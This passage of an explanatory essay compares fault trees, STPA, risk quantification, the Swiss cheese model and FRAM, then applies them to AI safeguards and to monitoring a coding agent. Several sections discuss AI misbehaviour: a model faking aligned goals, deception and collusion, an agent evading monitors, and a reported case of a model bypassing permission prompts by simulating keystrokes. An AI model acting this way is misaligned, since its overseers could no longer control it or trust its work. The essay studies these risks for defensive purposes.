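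Ladkin also admits that the usual methods miss important hazards. In 2005, after leaving Perth, a Boeing 777 pitched up and down without any command from its pilots because of a software error that he says those methods could never have identified. Fault tree analysis also lacks a reliable way to check whether a tree is complete. He thinks engineers could add such checks without learning "an entire sociological-system model". He also notes that other methods can improve on STPA. In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson took an example from Leveson's book and found problems that her analysis had missed, and a member of Ladkin's group then found some that Jackson had missed.

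### What a tree can contain

Leveson's slides compare STPA with fault tree analysis on a system with two relief valves, much like the tank in Thomas's story. If the pressure gets too high, an operator tells a computer to open valve 1 and can open valve 2 as a backup. In one STPA scenario that she says is missing from the fault tree, valve 1 sticks closed. The software reports that the valve is open because it has recorded sending the command, so the operator sees no need to open valve 2, and the system explodes.

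The scenario fits into a tree without difficulty:

- The pressure stays too high, if **all** of these happen (AND):
  - The pressure rises above the limit
  - Valve 1 stays closed
  - Valve 2 stays closed, if **at least one** of these happens (OR):
    - valve 2 is stuck
    - the operator is busy with another emergency
    - the operator misreads the pressure display
    - the operator believes that valve 1 is open, because the software reports its command as the valve's position

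This branch includes human error, a badly designed display and software that does what its designers specified. Analysts can also assign probabilities to its events. Suppose that each valve sticks once in 100 attempts, and ignore the operator's other mistakes. If the valves fail independently, both stay closed in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of emergencies. But if the operator always trusts the software, valve 2 stays closed whenever valve 1 sticks, so both stay closed in 0.01 of emergencies, 100 times as often.

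Leveson objects that design errors have no probabilities. In this case the error has a probability of 1, because the software makes the same false report every time valve 1 sticks. But the analyst cannot quantify an error that nobody has found. Once engineers know about this one, they will presumably install a sensor on the valve instead of calculating how much the error matters.

A tree can describe an accident in which nothing breaks, such as the one at Kletz's reactor. *From Our Readers* (Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos, 2002), a letter from three risk analysts to a safety journal, distinguishes a failure to operate from a failure to function. An air conditioner that runs but does not cool the room has failed to function. The analysts concede that most risk assessments include only failures to operate. But many assessments of nuclear plants also model how quickly operators respond, or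 whether a valve can close against the force of the flow during an accident. These models can use continuous quantities, so they are not restricted to events that either happen or do not.

The letter also answers the complaint that analysts multiply probabilities as though components were independent. Good assessments, it says, include a "beta factor", which is the share of a component's failures that also affect its twin. If each valve sticks with probability *p* and the beta factor is β, then

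P(both stick) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.00108, almost eleven times the figure for independent valves. Analysts estimate beta factors from records of real failures. This works for valves, which fail often enough to leave records, but a hospital with a new assistant would have none.

Critics therefore have a stronger case against fault trees when they point to what analysts actually put in them rather than to what the trees can contain. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, a university tutorial by Andrews and Lunt, defines a fault tree by the ways in which components fail, and a student who learns the method from it will probably look for broken parts. In STPA, analysts look for withheld, mistimed and unnecessary actions from the start.

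The letter has a weaker answer to drift. It acknowledges that assessments do not usually model management explicitly, and that an assessment no longer applies if complacency makes one of its assumptions false. The nuclear regulator therefore checks that plants still meet the assumptions, which is reasonable, but the protection then comes from the inspections. An assessment of the Bhopal plant made while the refrigeration was running would have become invalid when the managers switched it off, and protection would have depended on someone noticing the change.

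### Deciding what to fix first

An engineer who has found the hazards still has to decide where to spend money and time. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) argues that the purpose of quantifying risk is to guide this decision. An early study of the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units illustrates his argument. Engineers had used a qualitative method to identify 313 scenarios and put 106 on a list of critical items. The quantitative assessment attributed 99 per cent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the critical list.

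During construction of a chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah, a quantitative risk assessment found that the risk to workers was dominated by one scenario, in which vapour from the chemical agents built up in an airlock and ignited. The engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock. STPA could have identified the same hazard, but it does not by itself show that this hazard poses a greater risk to workers than all the others.

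Apostolakis argues that decisions should be "risk-informed, not risk-based". He wants engineers to keep their traditional safety requirements, such as backup systems and safety margins, and to treat risk estimates as one more source of advice. He also wants independent experts to review every assessment before anyone relies on it. In his view, experienced analysts care about the main scenarios and the uncertainties, and become suspicious when a probability is very low. Leveson's slides suggest ranking hazards by how easily people could control or mitigate them. But two hazards can be equally easy to fix even if one is a thousand times more likely, and a hospital that can afford only one repair would want to know which hazard is more likely.

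Apostolakis lists four things that current assessments handle badly or not at all:

- actions by operators that make an accident worse
- software failures
- safety culture
- errors in design and manufacturing.

This list closely matches Leveson's list of what causes modern accidents. He recommends traditional methods, such as testing, for some of these causes and praises his colleagues for not inventing failure rates for software. But the omissions affect the ranking. The 20 Shuttle scenarios accounted for 99 per cent of the probability in the model. If causes outside the model were together as likely to destroy the vehicle as those inside it, the 20 scenarios would account for just under half of the real risk.

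Engineers could check an earlier risk assessment against the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated that a reactor core would suffer severe damage once in 10,000 to 100,000 years of operation, much more often than experts had assumed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the study had also identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Both contributed to the accident.

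The study predicted the type of accident but not its details, and its findings would not have alerted the staff to a misleading light on the control panel. The American Nuclear Society calls the study prophetic. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an essay on an internet forum, gives the study less credit because it made so many small predictions that some were likely to come true. But the study also identified small leaks and operator error as important, and a plant manager could have acted on that without knowing exactly how an accident would unfold.

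The forecast was useful even though some of the calculations were poor. An outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods but called some of its calculations "indefensible". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., judged that the study's average risk was probably twelve times too high and its error bars thirteen times too narrow. Overstating every risk by the same factor does not change the ranking, but errors that affect some scenarios more than others can, such as omitted causes. The study's history also shows that a good ranking does not protect anyone by itself. About two months before the accident, the commission accepted the Lewis committee's criticism and warned its staff to be careful with such methods.

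### Numbers for AI risks

Two proposals from 2025 apply these ideas to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* provides a general framework and a workbook. Assessors start from aspects of an AI system and sample the possible hazards, because a system with such a wide range of capabilities has too many to cover. They then trace chains of causes forwards and backwards, much as in event trees and fault trees, estimate the risks, and record their reasoning and uncertainty. Sampling is sensible here, but it could miss a serious hazard.

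Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) carried out a more detailed exercise for SaferAI, a research organisation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They object that AI companies usually test whether a model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it does, but don't measure the risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

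Each of the nine models multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success from its steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, which they take from a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. An attacker has to succeed at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals launch 1,000 attacks a year, that each attack has five steps with a 0.5 chance of success at each, and that a successful attack costs the victim $400,000. About 31 attacks succeed (0.5⁵ = 0.031), and the damage is $12.5 million. If AI modestly raises the chance at each step, to 0.6, about 78 attacks succeed and the damage is $31 million, about two and a half times as much.

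Murray and colleagues obtained their numbers by following a procedure from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For attacks without AI, they used records of past incidents and had an expert review each risk model. For attacks with AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how each quantity would change if an AI system could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts made estimates for only one of the nine risk models, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers used language models in the role of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to calculate a range for the total damage.

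In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. No single quantity explained most of the increase across the models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts differed widely in how confident they were, and disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. The language models generally predicted less total risk than the experts, with greater certainty. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), so estimates for steps such as phishing depend on tests of other skills. The nine models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, although a real attacker might steal only part of the data.

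They considered attack trees, which resemble fault trees, but rejected them because a tree for one network would not represent others and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. Lack of data was therefore a bigger obstacle than the theory of causation. Some of their models still combine techniques using the AND and OR rules of a fault tree.

Cyberattacks suit this approach better than many other AI risks because an attack is a sequence of steps by someone who intends harm, and its cost in dollars is a workable measure of loss. Feedback is harder to include. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals may attempt them, and defenders may respond with AI of their own, so the four quantities can affect one another. Experts can allow for this in their estimates, but readers cannot tell from the multiplication whether they have.

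Murray and colleagues hope that publishing specific numbers will let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is an advantage over calling the risk "high". But the models assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they use a modified open model. The results therefore do not depend on the AI company's monitoring and access controls, or on who has the authority to restrict a model. As they stand, the models can help a bank decide which attacks to prepare for, but an AI company cannot use them to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

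## The Swiss cheese model in AI safety

AI companies seldom rely on a single safeguard. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen users' prompts, and monitor how people use the model afterwards. Advocates of this approach often explain it with the Swiss cheese model, in which accidents happen when gaps in successive defences line up. James Reason, an English psychologist who studied human error, developed the Swiss cheese model between the late 1980s and 2000. Its diagram looks like a chain of events because an arrow passes through one defence after another, but Reason also used the model to draw attention to managers and designers. Safety researchers still disagree about whether it is a chain-of-events model.

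### Slices and holes

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but unlike the holes in real cheese, they are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". An accident normally happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard reach someone.

Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that managers, designers and others created earlier, for instance through poor training or a cut in maintenance. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces this idea to Reason's two years at medical school. He compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", which contribute to a disease but cannot cause it alone. He first called them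 latent errors, but John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, persuaded him to change the name because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. Reason thought safety managers should concentrate on latent conditions, which they can find before an accident, whereas active failures are hard to predict.

In the hospital, the doctor who approves an excessive dose commits an active failure. The lack of any limit on the age of a recorded weight is a latent condition, and it makes a hole in both the doctor's check and the pharmacist's. Other holes come and go. The doctor may miss more errors on a busy night than the next morning.

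Reason and Wreathall drew the first version on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall sketched overlapping planes, which represented the nuclear industry's principle of defence in depth (several barriers between a hazard and the public), and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigations, later suggested the Swiss cheese image. Reason kept changing the diagram, and a 1995 version is surprisingly close to Leveson's later theory. It has arrows for feedback and describes an accident as a "loss of control over the risks causing damage". Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later publication that uses this version.

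### A picture and an argument

*Human error* was about hospitals, but the Swiss cheese model was easily adapted to AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends layers that include safety culture, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), anomaly detection, information security and transparency, so that the strengths of one layer compensate for the weaknesses of another. The cheese illustrates this design principle, but it is slightly misleading because safety culture affects how well people run every barrier, including the anomaly detector. If a company has a poor safety culture, its red team may get too little time and its staff may ignore alarms. Reason would probably have called that a latent condition, and drawing culture as just one more slice hides its effect on the others.

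The January edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for policymakers, uses the model to argue for "independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, others will still work. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together reduce infections substantially. The comparison is a good reason to think that imperfect measures can add up to strong protection, but it is not evidence that AI safeguards are as independent as vaccines and masks. Few things would disable both a vaccine and a mask, but a company might build a chatbot and the filter that checks its answers from the same language model. A request worded to fool one might then fool the other. The report also cautions that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own, partly because the approach focuses on preventing accidents and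 malfunctions.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* described developers as adopting defence in depth, with safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind appeals to the principle in its plans for preventing misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. As Dung and Mai describe them, both companies use the principle to argue for combining safeguards, not to calculate how well the combination works.

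People who use the Swiss cheese model need not reject Leveson's approach. The *Safety Engineering* chapter of Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety covers principles of safe design and recommends Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* as further reading, although that book criticises the model.

### Critics and defenders

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, places the Swiss cheese model among the linear "chain-of-failure" models, alongside the domino model of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next. She had written in 2011 that the two were the same model with different terminology. She also objected that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers and treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, calls the model "complex linear". He accepts that it includes the organisation, but says that causes still combine in one direction and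 that the remedy is always to strengthen the defences. Sidney Dekker worries that people who think this way will repair each part and neglect the system.

Larouzee and Le Coze reply that Leveson has misread the diagram, since its final event is the accident, not the unsafe act. They are right, but she could rephrase the objection to say that the unsafe act comes last before the accident. A better reply is that Reason had already dealt with this objection. After studying disasters such as the loss of Challenger, he added a path by which managers' decisions weaken the defences directly, and he later wrote that unsafe acts by front-line staff were common in accidents but "not essential". Larouzee and Le Coze also argue that the model is systemic because it explicitly includes senior decision-makers.

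These replies defend Reason better than they defend the model most people know. As Larouzee and Le Coze acknowledge, the critics were attacking the simple version of 2000. AI safety writers have borrowed the same version. It has no feedback arrows, and it gives little help with drift, as Safeguard's *Pure Reason* points out in an otherwise warm appreciation of his work. Reason once added a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, which shows that defences can wear away but doesn't explain why, for example, the managers at Bhopal switched off the refrigeration.

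Other critics find the model too vague because it does not specify what a hole is in a real organisation or why holes line up. Defenders can point to methods that fill in the details. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe four levels at which safety barriers can be missing or break down: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and the influence of the organisation. But people often use the picture without any such method, and understand it differently. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Only about half understood that the arrow in the picture led to a possible accident, and 30 per cent recognised an active error as one of the holes.

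Larouzee and Le Coze see the looseness of the Swiss cheese model as partly a strength, because people from different professions can discuss the same drawing. That is useful in a meeting about a hospital ward or an AI system, but less so when a company announces that its AI model has several layers of protection and readers have to guess what counts as a layer.

Reason worried in 1997 that investigators had begun to look too far from the accident for its causes. In 2006 he agreed that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. On their podcast, the safety researchers Provan and Rae dismissed this as "the worst excuse possible" for an academic. Their criticism is fair if someone uses the model to predict accidents, but a teaching aid does not have to be refutable. In 2008 Reason still considered the model systemic but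 thought its practical usefulness mattered more than its truth.

Larouzee and Le Coze add that critics of a famous model can gain reputations and consulting work by replacing it. Reason also had a commercial interest, since he and Wreathall ran a consulting company. These interests don't show whether the model is linear. An accident that researchers have analysed in several ways is better evidence on that question.

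### Three analyses of the Grayrigg derailment

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg, in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. The train had run over a set of points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another. The four metal stretcher bars that should have held these rails in position had all failed.

A local manager had volunteered to combine a routine check of the track with an inspection of his own on 18 February. He forgot to look at these points. Nobody noticed at the next day's review meeting, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. Short winter days, too few staff and a policy that restricted access to the track contributed to this lapse. Network Rail, which managed the track, also did not fully understand how to maintain points of this design.

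Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment using three methods: the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's adaptation of the Swiss cheese model, STAMP (using the CAST procedure), and AcciMap, a chart developed by Rasmussen that links decisions and events across the levels of an organisation and its regulators.

| Method | What the analysis emphasised | What it left unclear |
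|---|---|---|
| Adapted Swiss cheese | Few individual errors but many difficult local conditions and weak controls, often because of how Network Rail managed maintenance | How the organisation fitted together, and what information its managers lacked |
| AcciMap | How decisions at one level affected another, such as access policies that left less time for inspections | The same two matters, and the role of national government |
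| STAMP | Who was responsible for each constraint, and gaps in training and feedback; for example, the signalling system could not detect that the points had failed | Whether changes at Network Rail since 2002 had increased the danger |

All three analyses found causes well beyond the manager who forgot the inspection, which counts against the claim that a method based on the Swiss cheese model must end with an operator's mistake. STAMP covered feedback and the structure of the organisation more explicitly, but it took about twice as long as either of the others and did not produce a single diagram that a non-expert could follow. Underwood and Waterson therefore suggest that the adapted Swiss cheese model may suit working investigators, who are usually short of time, and STAMP may suit researchers.

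The comparison cannot show which method would have found more in a live investigation, because all three analyses drew on the same official report. Where the report lacked information, STAMP and AcciMap could only show that it was missing. Underwood also did both the Swiss cheese and STAMP analyses, so what he learned from one may have influenced the other.

Underwood and Waterson conclude that Swiss cheese "remains a viable model", because the Australian bureau added to Reason's ideas without removing any. This is rather generous, since the additions may be the main reason the bureau's version works. They themselves recommend applying the model through a detailed method, but most of the AI safety writers who borrow the model have not adopted one.

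At Grayrigg, the failure of one of the points' four stretcher bars also helped cause the failure of the others, so the bars can't be counted as four independent slices of cheese. Once a joint on one bar had failed and the gap between the rails was too wide, passing wheels repeatedly struck a movable rail, and the blows broke the remaining bars.

### Do ten layers make a system safe?

Dung and Mai quantify the Swiss cheese model by imagining ten safeguards that each fail once in ten attempts. All ten fail together once in ten billion attempts if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail on the same attempts.

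Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each of the ten safeguards fails in one attempt in ten overall, and that one attempt in 100 uses a trick that defeats them all. Otherwise, they fail independently. All ten will then fail in about one attempt in 100, which is no better than two independent safeguards. A company that multiplied the ten failure rates would underestimate the chance of all ten failing by a factor of 100 million.

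Dung and Mai do not claim that either of their figures describes a real AI system. They use the contrast to ask which safeguards share weaknesses, and compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models. In one, people rate the model's answers. In another, an AI system does the rating according to written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that five conditions could defeat all three:

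- The model's abilities become too great or grow too suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

They see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In theory, only the last of the five conditions could make both techniques fail. But debate may be expensive, and if developers decide not to pay for it, they have only one layer.

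Dung and Mai stress that these are judgements, not measurements. The judgements are not entirely consistent. For a technique called iterated amplification, they rule out deception and collusion between AI systems in their table but treat both as possible in their text. Some experimental evidence supports their concern, since standard training methods used together have failed to remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which may fail for different reasons.

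A company can reasonably use the Swiss cheese model to justify having several safeguards, and Dung and Mai's analysis suggests choosing ones with different weaknesses, even if a new safeguard is less reliable than the existing ones. But the model does not show how strong the combination is. If the company knows only that each of ten safeguards fails once in ten attempts, the probability that they all fail together could be anywhere from zero to 0.1. To narrow that range, the company would have to test the safeguards together, especially under conditions that might defeat several at once.

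## Resilience engineering, Safety-II and FRAM

Analysts use fault trees, STPA and the Swiss cheese model to study what could go wrong. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and the other founders of resilience engineering are at least as interested in work that goes well. For example, a busy hospital gives thousands of correct doses a week even though its wards are short of staff, some of its records are out of date and its rules do not fit every patient. Resilience engineers think this is possible because people constantly adjust how they work, and they think analysts who study only accidents will miss most of these adjustments.

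Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, quotes a definition of resilience as an organisation's ability to keep or regain a stable state, so it can continue working after a serious mishap or under constant stress. He also reports an objection that the field offers little new. Researchers on "high reliability organisations", which have few accidents despite dangerous work, had already spent years studying why things go right.

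### Why the same habit can help and harm

Hollnagel calls the conventional view of safety Safety-I. In *Health Care*, Hollnagel (2017) describes it as the view that a system is safe if as little as possible goes wrong. He thinks it depends on a "hypothesis of different causes", the idea that good outcomes happen when people and machines work as planned, and bad ones come from malfunctions, errors and broken rules. If that were true, managers could make a hospital safer just by removing the malfunctions and enforcing the rules.

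In Safety-II, Hollnagel's alternative, safety means that things go right under varying conditions. He argues that success and failure both come from how people adapt their work to the time, staff and information they have, which are never quite enough. These adjustments are approximate and usually work, but they occasionally lead to failure.

A doctor who has begun to skim the assistant's draft orders saves a few minutes on each one and spends them with patients, who are better off for it on most days. Then she approves an ordinary-looking draft that contains a wrong dose. An investigator might call her careless for a habit that her manager would have called efficient the day before. Hollnagel calls her choice to skim an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off.

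Resilience engineers also distinguish work as imagined, which is how rules, textbooks and managers describe a job, from work as done, which is how people actually do it. In the STPA example, the doctors' unwritten reliance on blank doses was part of work as done.

Hollnagel argues in an article from the Flight Safety Foundation that people came to see human operators as the weak link in safety after the Three Mile Island accident. The obvious solutions were to replace operators with automation or to make them follow procedures strictly. He objects that both reduce the variability people need when conditions change. For example, a pharmacist who follows a checklist exactly will not phone the ward about a dose that is within the limits but looks odd for that patient.

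Hollnagel lists four abilities that a resilient organisation needs. In the hospital, they would mean that staff can:

- respond to trouble, for instance by working out doses themselves when the assistant is unavailable
- monitor signs of approaching trouble, such as a growing queue of orders at the pharmacy
- learn from ordinary days as well as accidents
- anticipate changes further ahead, such as a new version of the assistant.

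Woods has focused on what happens when events exceed what an organisation has prepared for. He calls the ability to stretch at that point, rather than suddenly break down, "graceful extensibility". A hospital with no spare pharmacists might work perfectly for months and still have very little of it.

### How FRAM works

Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variations in coupled activities can combine into an accident. The analyst first lists the activities the work requires, which FRAM calls functions, and names each with a verb. A function has up to six aspects, which the table describes for a pharmacist's function in the hospital, "to check the order".

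| Aspect | Meaning | In the pharmacist's check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it changes | The order that the doctor has approved |
| Output | The result | An order released to the ward or sent back |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The pharmacist has access to the patient's record |
| Resource | What the function uses | The pharmacist's time |
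| Control | What regulates the function | The published dose range and the hospital's rules |
| Time | Any limits on timing | The order must be ready for the next drug round |

The analyst then looks for couplings, where the output of one function is an input, precondition, resource, control or time limit of another. The doctor's function "to approve the draft" produces the approved order, which is the input to the pharmacist's check. Management's function "to set dosing rules" produces a control for that check. On the diagram, functions are hexagons and couplings are the lines between them, so the lines show which functions depend on which, not the order of events on a particular day.

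Next, the analyst describes how each output normally varies in precision and timing, and asks how these variations could combine. Suppose the ward puts off weighing patients until the afternoon because the mornings are busy. The doctors approve their orders in one batch after the morning round, so forty orders reach the pharmacist an hour before the noon drug round, leaving her ninety seconds for each. One patient has lost a lot of weight since he was last weighed. On a quiet day the pharmacist would have noticed the old date on his recorded weight and phoned the ward, but this time she only checks the dose against that weight before releasing it.

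None of the three variations is unusual or would cause harm by itself. Hollnagel borrows the word "resonance" from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can make a swing go very high. Variations can also cancel each other out, as they would if the late weighing happened on a quiet day at the pharmacy. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to damp the dangerous combinations. Here, the ward could weigh patients before the morning round, or the doctors could send their orders in smaller batches.

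A fault tree could include an old weight and a hurried check, but the analyst would need to know that both tend to happen on the same mornings. With FRAM, the analyst looks for such connections directly, though this takes some effort. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, which covers drug infusions at a veterinary hospital, describes the method as demanding, time-consuming and subjective. Analysts can even end up quibbling over whether to call something a precondition or a resource. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* also cites a warning that the diagrams can become too complex for clinicians who do not know the method.

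### Six functions around a coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies both STPA and FRAM to a composite AI company. It uses a six-function FRAM model to examine whether ordinary work could weaken the company's control over its coding agent even if every safeguard worked as designed.

| Function | Who or what performs it | How it ordinarily varies |
|---|---|---|
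| To develop software using an AI agent | A developer | Instructions may be detailed or vague; the developer may read each action before approving it or approve by reflex |
| To generate and execute code changes | The agent | Code may be correct or contain subtle security defects; the agent's explanation may be accurate or misleading |
| To integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Review may be careful or cursory |
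| To monitor and oversee agent activity | Monitoring models and a human analyst | Risk scores may miss new kinds of behaviour or arrive late |
| To provide infrastructure and computing power | Platform engineers | The analysts treat it as stable |
| To set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints | Safety staff, managers and security staff | The analysts treat it as stable during a single coding task |

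The couplings reveal some weak points. The decision to accept a change draws on the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the review policy and the monitor's risk score. But the monitor examines a session only after it ends, so the reviewer may accept the code before the score arrives. The policy function supplies the developer's coding standards, the agent's permissions, the reviewer's requirements and the monitor's alert thresholds, so it affects all four at once.

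The analysts then asked what would happen if several functions varied at the same time, each within acceptable limits. They found four patterns.

#### Controls loosen together

Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows, so reviewers have less time for each one. Nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures: the wish to work faster, tiredness with false alarms, and growing trust in the agent.

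Suppose that four independent controls each miss one harmful change in ten, so that all four miss the same change 1 time in 10,000. If one control becomes twice as likely to miss a harmful change, that rate rises to 2 in 10,000. If all four do, it rises to 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000, though the people responsible for each control would see only a doubling.

This is the drift that Rasmussen described, and a shared policy function is one way it spreads. The analysts had defined policy as stable, so they had to relax their model to include drift.

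#### A model upgrade outdates the monitoring

The monitoring team sets its alerts according to how the current model behaves. When the company installs a new model, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the alerts stay the same. The alerts may then no longer fit the agent's behaviour, even if the new model works as its developers intended and the monitor works as it did before. This mismatch is most likely if employees receive the model before the company has finished testing it or adapting the monitor.

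#### The agent's code becomes the standard

The agent writes code, a developer submits it, and the company adds it to the codebase. The agent then reads that codebase as context for its next task. Over time, more of the tests, documentation and examples that people use to judge new code come from the agent.

Suppose the agent tends to leave out a check on who may open a file. At first, a reviewer notices because the surrounding code includes the check. A year later, most of the surrounding code leaves it out too, and the tests, which the agent also wrote, do not cover it. The reviewer still compares new code with the company's usual practice, which is now to omit the check.

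#### The explanation anchors the reviewer

The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, instead of working out independently what the code does. The analysts stress that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can be anchored this way. The explanation can also mislead without being deceptive, for example if the agent misjudges the code and describes a security check as redundant.

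### What FRAM added

All four patterns lead to hazards that the analysts had already listed in their STPA. Their loss scenarios also included too much trust in automation and the gradual acceptance of warning signs. FRAM identified few new dangers in this case, but it explained how some of the known hazards could develop. The best example is the codebase pattern, where STPA had identified the hazard that an agent might influence the tests used to judge it. FRAM showed how this could happen through months of ordinary use, without any person or agent trying to corrupt the tests.

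The analysts discarded two other patterns. In one, sensitive information left the company as a side effect of the agent's normal work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In the other, the control infrastructure gradually deteriorated, which turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Their reporting of these patterns is useful because the diagram did not show that they were worthless, so the analysts had to judge that themselves. As in their STPA, they had a language model suggest some of the candidates.

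The lack of inside access limited the FRAM analysis more than the STPA. Hollnagel intended FRAM for work as done, which an analyst has to observe, but company documents mostly describe work as imagined. The analysts could say that an explanation might anchor reviewers, but not how often this happens or how many defects get through as a result.

FRAM also assumes that machines vary little compared with people. The coding agent is an exception because its output can vary as much as a person's, much faster, and without the social accountability that restrains a human programmer. The analysts dropped the assumption and suggested that FRAM may need a new category for such functions.

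The last assumption is that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. If an agent adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitor, its variations would not be the ordinary kind that FRAM is meant to analyse. This is a practical concern because Anthropic has documented a model bypassing permission prompts by simulating keystrokes. The analysts' STPA scenarios include an agent finding a way around a restriction. Their four FRAM patterns could occur even with a cooperative agent, since none requires the agent to act strategically, but a company that used only FRAM would miss an agent that was deliberately evading its controls.

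Research in hospitals comes closer to the observation Hollnagel had in mind. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* compares a FRAM model of wound care after surgery, built from 28 observations, with descriptions in the literature. The researchers wanted to design robots that could assist with the work, and they argue that developers usually rely on textbooks and policies, which leave out how staff adapt. A robot that can follow only the textbook procedure may be useless when a nurse has to depart from it.

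Designers can learn from the observations what a robot would need to cope with, but the observations were made before the robot's arrival, so they cannot show how nurses would change their habits around it. To learn this about doctors using the drug-order assistant, the hospital would need to watch them before the assistant was introduced and again several months later, once they were used to its drafts.

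### Leveson's objections

Leveson edited *Resilience Engineering* with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but by 2020 she was describing Safety-II as "a giant step backward". She based this judgement on Hollnagel's two books about Safety-II, and criticised his account of conventional safety, his idea of success and his method.

Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man. She writes that in forty years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that mainly waits for accidents and then reacts. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments before anyone catches an infection. Haavik lends her some support in his review, noting that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label Safety-I. But Leveson does accept Hollnagel's claim that linear accident models are still widespread, which is the part of his description that matters most for the dispute over event chains.

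Leveson also finds "things going right" too vague to guide anyone. In her 2026 version of the argument, written for health care, a chemical plant meets its daily production quota while polluting the surrounding area, so more things have gone right but the plant is no safer. Haavik lists a related criticism, that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I as soon as someone defines the limits of success. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because if the hospital decides that "going right" means every patient receives a safe dose on time, it has restated two of the hazards from its STPA in positive terms.

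Leveson is equally sceptical about learning from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose, and those uneventful treatments could only have made the staff more confident. People who skip a step without consequences learn that skipping it is safe, until conditions change. This is a good argument against treating a lack of accidents as evidence of safety, but Hollnagel's proposal is to study how people do their everyday work. An observer can record that staff skip a step without concluding that skipping it is safe.

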